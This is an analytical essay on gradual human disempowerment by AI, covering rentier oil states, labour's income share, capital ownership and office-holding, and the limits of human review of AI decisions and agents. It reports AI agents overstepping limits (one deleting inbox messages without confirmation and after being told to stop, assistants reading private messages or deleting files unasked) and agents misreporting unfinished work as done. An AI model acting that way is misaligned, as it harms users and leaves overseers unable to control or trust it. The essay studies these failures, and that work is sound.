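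The same theory gives some reason to expect rights to outlast the threat that produced them. Rulers could have offered protesters money, but they could have stopped paying once the protests ended. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites offered the vote instead because it was harder to take back, which made the promise believable. If so, today's voters may keep a good deal of influence even after their governments stop needing them. But governments can take the vote back, as Southern US states did from Black citizens around 1900, while white landowners still depended on their labour.

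### What happened in oil states

Some governments already have a large income that depends little on the work of most of their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples rely on oil revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such governments should be less responsive to their people than governments that depend on ordinary taxes.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were more likely to be authoritarian. He found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers, and it lets a country grow rich without the education and specialised jobs that tend to help people organise.

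Comparisons between countries don't isolate the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many other ways, and Saudi Arabia had a powerful monarchy before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore studied individual countries over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. They found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources.

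Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data using the same models. They agreed that oil wealth may not have affected democracy before the 1970s, but found a pronounced effect since about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and its income, after which oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely. The political scientist Lall later estimated the many missing values in the data and also found a negative relationship between oil and democracy, but only after governments had taken over the oil.

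The timing supports the rentier explanation, since oil in the ground shouldn't affect politics until the government gets the money. It also suggests that AI's political effect will depend partly on who receives the income from AI. However, the finding is mostly about whether authoritarian governments survive. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships.

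Norway was a democracy long before companies found large oil reserves off its coast in 1969. It had a parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913. The government takes most of the oil profits and saves much of the money in a public fund, and Norway is still one of the most democratic countries. So a government can receive a very large income that doesn't depend on most people's work and still answer to them. It probably helped that Norwegians already had parties, unions, courts and a free press when the money arrived, and could argue about what to do with it.

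Norway is only a partial test, because its government never stopped needing Norwegians. It still pays for most public services out of ordinary taxes, conscripts soldiers, and relies on people to teach, nurse and keep records. Oil revenue can replace taxes but not the work of nurses or soldiers, while AI might replace all of these. Authoritarian oil states are also only a partial test, because their rulers still need loyal officers and officials. If AI made all these groups unnecessary, the effect on politics could be larger than any effect found in the oil data.

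Oil states also show that people can lack influence without being poor. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide public jobs, subsidies and free health care. But Saudi citizens have no elected national parliament. Their position is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment, and it could get worse if the money ran out or the rulers decided to stop sharing it.

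### How much of national income workers receive

If employers were coming to need people less, a fall in workers' share of national income might be one of the first signs. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). In the official yearly series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, the figure was 49.5% in 1929, peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was 51.9% in 2024. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below 50% since 1929.

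Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The 49.6% figure is a share of gross domestic income, which measures the same total as GDP in a different way, but it counts only employees. Broader measures of labour's share, such as the one in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, also include what self-employed people earn by working. The gap between 60% and 49.6% therefore doesn't show that workers' share has fallen by ten percentage points.

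A third measure covers businesses outside farming. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) puts labour's share there at about 63% for much of the late twentieth century. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that it was down to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. So workers' share has fallen on more than one measure and has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

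Much of this fall happened too early for recent AI to have caused it. The share for non-farm businesses had already dropped to 56.0% by the end of 2011, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Gregory Daco, an economist interviewed by Roytburg, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of ordinary automation and cost-cutting. New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics, found that the decline after the pandemic resembled those after earlier recessions. It came from falling shares within industries, and hardly at all from a shift towards industries that employ fewer people.

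Part of the fall in labor's share of income may also come from how income is counted. According to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick trace about a third of the fall to business owners, such as doctors and consultants, who report income from their own work as profit to save tax. The think tank ITIF points out that gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would get if they let their homes. Rental income rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries. But homeowners' notional rent can't explain the whole fall, because the labor share for non-farm businesses excludes it and has also reached a record low.

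Other economists do blame AI. S&P Global (2026) calls it a leading contributor since the pandemic and quotes an economist at the lender Navy Federal, who says that companies are putting so much money into data centres that the returns go largely to shareholders. The timing gives this view mixed support. Yearly figures show that employees' share rose slightly between 2022 and 2024, the first two years after ChatGPT came out. It then fell from 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to 49.6% a year later. This 1.8-point drop is larger than any between one yearly average and the next since 1946. Quarterly figures are noisier than yearly ones and are often revised, but the drop is big enough that explanations based on earlier decades may not fully explain it.

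Even if AI did cause labour's share of income to fall, the fall wouldn't directly measure how much leverage workers had lost. If AI makes shareholders richer while a company needs its staff as much as before, labour's share falls but a strike would do just as much damage. The technicians who keep a data centre running may receive a tiny part of its revenue and still be able to shut it down. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, says that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past half-decade. A better way to test that claim would be to measure how often employers give way when workers threaten to leave or strike, and whether they give way less often in jobs that AI can do.

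## Whether ownership and public office would keep people in control

People whose work nobody needs may still own property or hold office. A landlord can live on rent without having a job, and a minister can close a hospital without knowing how to run one. If AI did nearly all the work, workers would lose their leverage, but owners and officeholders might keep their control.

### The case that owners and officeholders keep control

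In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity would then lose its economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to whoever owns the data centres, robots, land and companies, and those owners are people. They don't have to be good at business, because they can have AI systems invest for them.

A society might decide to let AI systems earn wages. Davidson expects those wages to be low, because anyone with enough computing power can make more copies of an AI worker. The copies would compete for work until each earned barely enough to pay for the computing power it ran on, which would leave nothing to save. If AI systems did earn more than that, governments could take more than half of it in taxes and give the money to people.

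Davidson makes a similar argument about public office. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. Their AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have selfish reasons to listen. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people, and finds it much harder to see how everyone could lose it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

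### Who would own the capital

Most people own little capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, all taken from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). The ability to work is spread much more evenly, since everyone has one brain and brains can't be inherited as capital can.

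Suppose a mining town has 100 adults and an income of 10 million a year. Wages make up 6 million, which the adults share equally, and the other 4 million goes to the ten of them who own the mine. The ten owners get 460,000 each, and the other ninety adults get 60,000 each. If AI systems take over all the work and the town's income doubles, each owner gets 2 million and the other ninety get nothing.

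In the past, owners' investments tended to help workers too. Trammell and Patel explain that hammers are worth less when there aren't enough hands to use them, so a growing stock of hammers makes hands more valuable. If robots can do the workers' part, owners can keep accumulating capital without raising wages. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to eventually control nearly everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different prediction, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return, so each person's share of wealth stays the same. People who start with nothing do badly under both predictions.

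The mine's owners might also live abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains from AI go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which only 45% of the extra profits from automation reach the country's own households. The rest may stay with firms or go to managers, suppliers or foreign investors. The 45% is an assumption, but the true figure could easily be lower for a country with no large AI companies.

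Davidson's objection is therefore strongest when applied to humanity as a whole. It is much weaker for most individuals, as Davidson accepts. Whether they shared in the owners' income would depend on the votes, goodwill and other influence they still had after losing their wages.

### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could lose out in the end, through relative disempowerment or, at worst, absolute disempowerment.

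Suppose people direct 95% of the world's resources, and AI systems direct the other 5% for purposes that no person chose. People then direct 19 times as much as AI systems do. If the AI-directed part grows faster by g a year, the ratio after t years is 19e^(−gt), and the two parts are equal when

t = ln(19) / g.

With a gap of 5 percentage points a year, this takes about 59 years. With a gap of 20 points, it takes about 15.

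This shift depends only on the gap in growth rates, so people could be getting richer the whole time. If the resources they direct grow by 2% a year and the population stays the same, people will be about three times as rich after 59 years, when they direct half of all resources, and about ten times as rich after 118 years, when they direct only 5%. This is relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide it. Economic growth would look excellent even if almost all of it served purposes unrelated to people.

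Having ten times as much money wouldn't let people buy ten times as much of everything, because factories can make more medicine but nobody can make much more land. If land goes to the highest bidder and everyone spends the same fraction of their resources on it, people who direct 5% of resources will get 5% of the land, down from 95%. Farming alone now uses nearly half of the world's habitable land. Unless people had learned to grow food on far less land, they could have better medicine and entertainment than ever and still go hungry, which would be absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues add that businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on if serving AI systems paid better.

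People who already owned land could refuse to sell it. Relative disempowerment would therefore threaten tenants before landowners, as long as someone still enforced the landowners' rights.

### Why the AI-directed part might grow faster

Resources directed by AI systems could grow faster than people's only if no owner took them back as profit. They would also have to earn higher returns, or AI systems would have to reinvest more of the earnings. If both groups earn 10% a year, but people spend half their earnings while AI systems reinvest everything, people's resources grow by 5% a year and the AI-directed resources by 10%. AI systems could therefore open a 5-point gap in growth rates without being better investors. A 20-point gap would be much harder to sustain for 15 years, because people would have to be unable to buy into or tax whatever was growing so fast.

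Davidson doubts that competition would lead AI systems to own anything. Competition may push companies to let AI make their decisions, but an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still collect the profit. That company would be just as competitive as one whose AI kept the money. Davidson accepts, though, that people might give AI systems property out of sympathy.

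One commenter on Davidson's notes was less sure that low wages would stop AI systems from saving, because ordinary companies also face competition and some still earn more than they spend and grow. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though they might come close. The commenter also suggested that AI systems could disguise their own consumption as business spending. Davidson thought this was a distinctive way for the economy to tilt towards what AI systems want, and that it would avoid tax.

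Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people could lose most of their share of the economy even if they started out owning all of it and nobody used force. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. But they lost most of their relative power over the next 100 to 200 years, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

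Much of the growth came from new businesses whose founders began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, which gave landowners little chance to buy in. Investors today have a similar problem, because index funds hold established companies and miss most start-ups. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson replied that such restrictions favour the people allowed to invest, but not obviously AI systems.

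Millidge also argues that small losses add up. If the original owners let 1% of the value go to newcomers in each round of growth, their share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half of new value. If they kept only half each round, their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds. These calculations assume that value moves only from the original owners to newcomers, and that the newcomers keep it.

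In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers kept the new wealth because they wanted to be rich themselves. Aligned AI systems would instead work to enrich their owners. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which Millidge reposted on the forum LessWrong, imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their share. Another reader said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and someone replied that very few of the old landowning class still live on rents. If the heirs are rich but no longer run their countries, they are a fairly good example of relative disempowerment.

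Millidge and Davidson disagree less than they seem to. Millidge expects people's wealth to grow while their share of the total shrinks, and sees little direct economic reason to build AI systems that pursue their own long-term aims. The worry is that such systems will appear anyway, through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. Ownership looks like a good way to protect people's control if AI systems work for their owners, but a poor one if the systems have other aims and can keep what they earn.

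### Companies run by AI but owned by people

The law could let AI systems run companies without letting them own any. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would have AI managers and identifiable human owners. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass on limited permissions to other AI systems, such as authority to spend up to $100 on purchases. If an AI system caused harm, a court could find out which A-corp it acted for and who owned it. The owners would normally risk only the value of their stake, as shareholders do now.

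This would go beyond current company law in places like Delaware, where a corporation's directors must be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

The owner of an A-corp could take all its assets as dividends and close it down, which seems to fit Davidson's picture. But Arbel and colleagues note that an owner might do better by giving the AI managers "salaries", in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for their own goals. This would give owners a commercial reason to let AI systems direct resources for themselves, even if competition didn't require it. Owners would have no such reason if the AI systems were fully aligned, because the systems' goals would already match their own.

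Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps, and voters could ban them from critical industries or tie their size to their record of good behaviour. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inequality, but a weaker answer to the worry about disempowerment, because it assumes that voters will keep enough influence to impose such rules.

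An AI business might also have no owner anyone can find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that AI combined with automated payments and contracts could keep providing services indefinitely without human oversight. If such a system paid for its own computing power and reinvested the rest of its income, it would have the kind of independent resources that Davidson doubts competition would produce. Arbel and colleagues would make this harder by requiring AI systems that take significant actions in public to act through a registered A-corp.

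AI agents already spend money, mostly in tiny amounts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis on x402, a system that lets software pay for online services with cryptocurrency. On the Base blockchain, software had made about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million a little over a year later. Over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents, so those small payments totaled roughly $12 million at most. Agents buy things like computing power and up-to-date data without asking a person to approve each purchase.

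The money still comes from people, because developers fill the agents' wallets. Grigera Naón reports that around 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis counted received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that agents are spending allowances rather than saving. The payments company Ant International now offers a business account that agents can use within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents will need their own money. The share of the world's resources that AI systems direct for their own purposes is probably close to zero, far below the 5% in the example above.

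### Whether owners could enforce their claims

Owning something only helps if other people respect that ownership. In a reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit wrote that property rights depend on state enforcement, so people would rely on the state more if they lived off capital. Davidson asked why, given that savings and investments already depend entirely on the state. Another commenter answered that workers who lose their savings can keep earning, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

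Legal ownership has failed to protect people who lacked political support. After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, made landlords sell more than a third of the country's farmland, mostly for resale to tenants. Inflation soon made the payments they received almost worthless. The reform helped a great many tenants, so it isn't an argument for always protecting owners. But if most people came to live on capital income, they could be in the landlords' position, with a legal claim to wealth that a stronger group wanted.

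Owners can also lose control even when the law fully protects their property. Millidge points out that shareholders have little power over managers, who know the business better and have more reason to pay attention to it than someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies. AI managers could know even more and act too fast for any shareholder to follow.

Owners don't always lose much by being uninformed. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies do, and they still receive dividends. They can rely on auditors and courts, or sell their shares if a company does badly. Those protections would weaken if the auditors were AI systems that shared the AI managers' aims, or if every other company had the same kind of managers.

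To make the best case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson describes a scenario in which competition forces people to use superintelligent AI systems, because anyone who refuses falls behind. These systems give people less than 1% of the value they create and divert the rest to other purposes. People could still own everything on paper, but they would decide very little about what the economy was for. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because AI systems that weren't seeking power could help people fix the problem.

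### Holding office without power

Officeholders can keep their formal authority after losing their influence. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and how to spend the money. Today the agency collects taxes in his name, but he has almost no say in either.

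Another commenter objected that British monarchs didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up powers partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. So the British monarchy shows that an office can become ceremonial, but it is weak evidence that today's leaders could lose their power without a fight.

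Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If the systems serve the state as an institution, presidents and ministers may end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If the systems serve one person, such as the president, that person comes close to being a dictator, and Kulveit expects other people and institutions to resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals.

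A co-author of Kulveit's replied that leaders might foresee losing control to AI and accept it. They might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI systems took over. Their rivals would then be under pressure to make similar bargains, because anyone who held out could lose power much sooner. For a few well-advised people to reach the agreement Davidson describes, they would also have to settle how to divide the benefits, and leaders often fail to do that even when an agreement would help them all.

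Leaders might also lose the ability to use their authority. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that treat human deliberation as a delay and bypass it more and more often. Officials then lose the expertise they would need to challenge the AI systems, while elections and budget votes continue as before. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These dates deserve little weight, since they come from a model of institutions that don't exist yet. The loss of expertise is easier to believe. A health minister who has only ever signed budgets written by AI systems would still have the legal power to reject one, but might not be able to tell when to do so.

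## What happens to control when decisions are delegated to AI

A health minister who signs whatever budget an AI system writes has delegated the decision, even if it is still legally the minister's. Most delegation is more ordinary, as when a bank lets software approve payments, a welfare office lets it pick claims to investigate, or someone lets an AI agent tidy a full inbox. Whether the person or organization still controls the outcome depends on what happens between the instruction and the result.

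### From instruction to result

Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. The managers want to treat people sooner, but they don't say so. The agent texts everyone on the list to ask whether they still need treatment and removes anyone who doesn't reply within a week. The list gets much shorter, although the hospital is treating no more patients than before.

The managers can't tell from the agent's weekly report that it is wrongly removing patients from the waiting list, because the report gives only the list's length. The agent also has no information that many older patients lack a mobile phone. The managers could insist on approving removals, but a manager who receives 400 names at five o'clock on a Friday will probably approve them all. The hospital can then put the patients back only if it kept a copy of the old list. Otherwise, some of them will get sicker while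 they wait for a letter that won't be sent.

People can lose control at any of these points, through a vague goal, missing information, an unchecked action or irreversible damage. Each is a failure of the control loop, in which people sense, decide, act and sense again. A weakness at one point matters less if the others are sound. For example, the vague instruction would have done little harm if someone had seen the removals in time or could easily have reversed them.

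A clear instruction isn't enough by itself to control an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Nothing outside the agent enforced the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming. It continued after the researcher told it to stop.

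### How many mistakes reviewers can catch

The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks a machine's decision and can change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of review. A person can approve every decision, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its objectives and look at the overall results. People who must approve every decision start approving without looking when there is too much to read. People who watch the system become less alert over time, and those who see only overall results find out late about harm to individuals.

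A small team can check only a small share of the decisions an AI system makes. Suppose a welfare agency's system makes 12,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 240 errors. Ten reviewers who each check one decision every ten minutes for eight hours will check 480, or 4% of the total. If they pick these at random, they will see about 9.6 of the errors. If they spot 60% of those, they will catch about 6 errors a day and miss 234.

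Reviewers can catch more errors by checking the riskiest decisions first. If the decisions they check are wrong five times as often as average, they will see 48 errors and catch about 29. This is a big improvement with no extra staff, but 211 errors still get through. Checking every decision would take 250 reviewers, who would still miss 96 errors.

In general, the expected number of errors caught is

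k × e × m × d,

where k is the number of checks, e is the system's error rate, m is how many times more common errors are in the checked sample than overall, and d is the share of errors that reviewers spot when they see them. The total number of decisions doesn't appear. If the agency doubles its decisions to 24,000 a day without hiring anyone, the reviewers still catch 29 errors, and the number they miss rises from 211 to 451.

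A more accurate system is better for claimants but makes reviewing harder. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the system makes only 24 errors a day, and random checks turn up about one of them. Each reviewer then sees a mistake about once every ten working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

Reviewers who check only the cases that AI flags as risky also miss any errors in the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors that AI flags. Seventeen jurisdictions meet the target if reviewers check only flagged cases, and 24 do if they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

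Systems with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the system that needed less review gave better signals about which of its answers were doubtful.

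Review can do more than this arithmetic suggests, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. The six errors that reviewers catch on Monday may have the same cause as hundreds of others. A 4% sample may be plenty if the agency finds and fixes that cause, but if it only corrects the six cases, the software will keep making the same error.

### What people do when asked to check a machine

The 60% detection rate above is only an assumption, and some evidence suggests that it is generous. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by having someone click a button. Another fourteen stress that officials can use their own discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human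 input without defining it precisely. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies expect.

People sometimes trust machines too much. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also overrule machines in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States often reject a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

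Green also argues that weak oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. This is a problem for the tracing condition of meaningful human control, which requires someone who understands the system and can fairly answer for it. A clerk with ten minutes per case may be easy to blame but neither understand the system nor be fairly answerable for it.

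The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did a task. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

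Whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the AI.

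Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated this work with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (a loss of 0.35). Only a small part of the data included AI working alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. The update is itself an example of delegation, because AI agents found and screened the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and they admit that these checks were small.

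If this pattern holds, human review will make decisions less accurate in more and more areas as AI improves. That isn't a decisive reason to drop human review, because the experiments score people against an answer the experimenters already know. A reviewer at a welfare agency may know something about the claimant that isn't in the file, or may think the rule itself is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or abstract argument.

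Some kinds of review work fairly well. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that untrained people caught about 80% of a face recognition system's false matches at its strictest setting. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder to spot. AI can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork for court rulings against debtors who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant that gave citations, they made 48% fewer errors on the debtor's address and 62% fewer on one of the balances, and they generally worked faster.

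### Two welfare scandals

Failures of review and appeal have already done serious harm in the Netherlands and Australia, with software much simpler than today's AI.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. High-scoring applications went to an official, but the official received no explanation of the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). If officials found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority often demanded a full year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

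Parents who appealed got little help. The authority withheld or blacked out parts of their files, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since officials' own investigations also brought many families under suspicion. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. People could review decisions at nearly every stage, but the reviewers applied a harsh rule to families the system had already marked as suspicious.

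Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to look for welfare overpayments. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software divided the total by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and would flag them as owing money.

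Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare staff contacted employers for pay records when a claimant's reported income didn't match tax records. Robodebt left claimants to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million before it conceded in court, in November 2019, that averaging a person's annual income could not establish a debt.

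Appeals detected this mistake. From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't change the scheme or challenge those rulings at a higher level, where a decision would have been public, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department had the information it needed to fix the cause of the errors more than two years before it stopped using averaging this way, which suggests that more reviewers would have made little difference.

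### Supervising AI agents

Reviewing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a decision about a single claim, because an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. Many organisations respond by limiting how long agents work without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Programmers tend to give their agents more freedom, so most of the evidence about what happens when agents work with less intervention comes from programming.

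Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. People seem to exercise more control when they judge something they understand and care about.

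Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Only 6 testers refused a command that the check allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

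Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most approval requests with this automated check, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Users who accept the change delegate both the work and its review to systems made by the same company. This can be worthwhile, but it makes them more dependent on that company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

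Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason developers approve AI agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than other developers, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

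Requests for approval are often impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of interruptions. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a routine-looking installation command may run a script that could contain anything.

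People can also feel in control even when they aren't protecting themselves very well. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Others wrote their own rules in advance, and 81% of those rules were "ask me". When the assistant asked them about an unrequested action, they said yes 67% of the time. Participants reported high control under every arrangement.

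Some of those approvals were probably reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and someone who agrees to an unexpected but useful action hasn't lost control. But about a third of those who had to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain as agreement to a useful action.

People can approve fewer of an AI's actions individually without losing control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where their attention is most useful.

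The best long-run evidence comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. The average developer proposed about 21 code changes a month before the order and 44 by April 2026. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

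Despite this, the share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, which is good evidence against the view that less human review quickly leads to chaos. He and colleagues caution that reverts don't capture defects nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. Mistakes in delegated work are also unusually easy to undo in software, because programmers can restore old versions, whereas a welfare agency can't undo an eviction in the same way.

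Who uses AI may also partly explain why AI-assisted work gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes to open-source AI projects, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

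Reviewers have particular trouble noticing what is missing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

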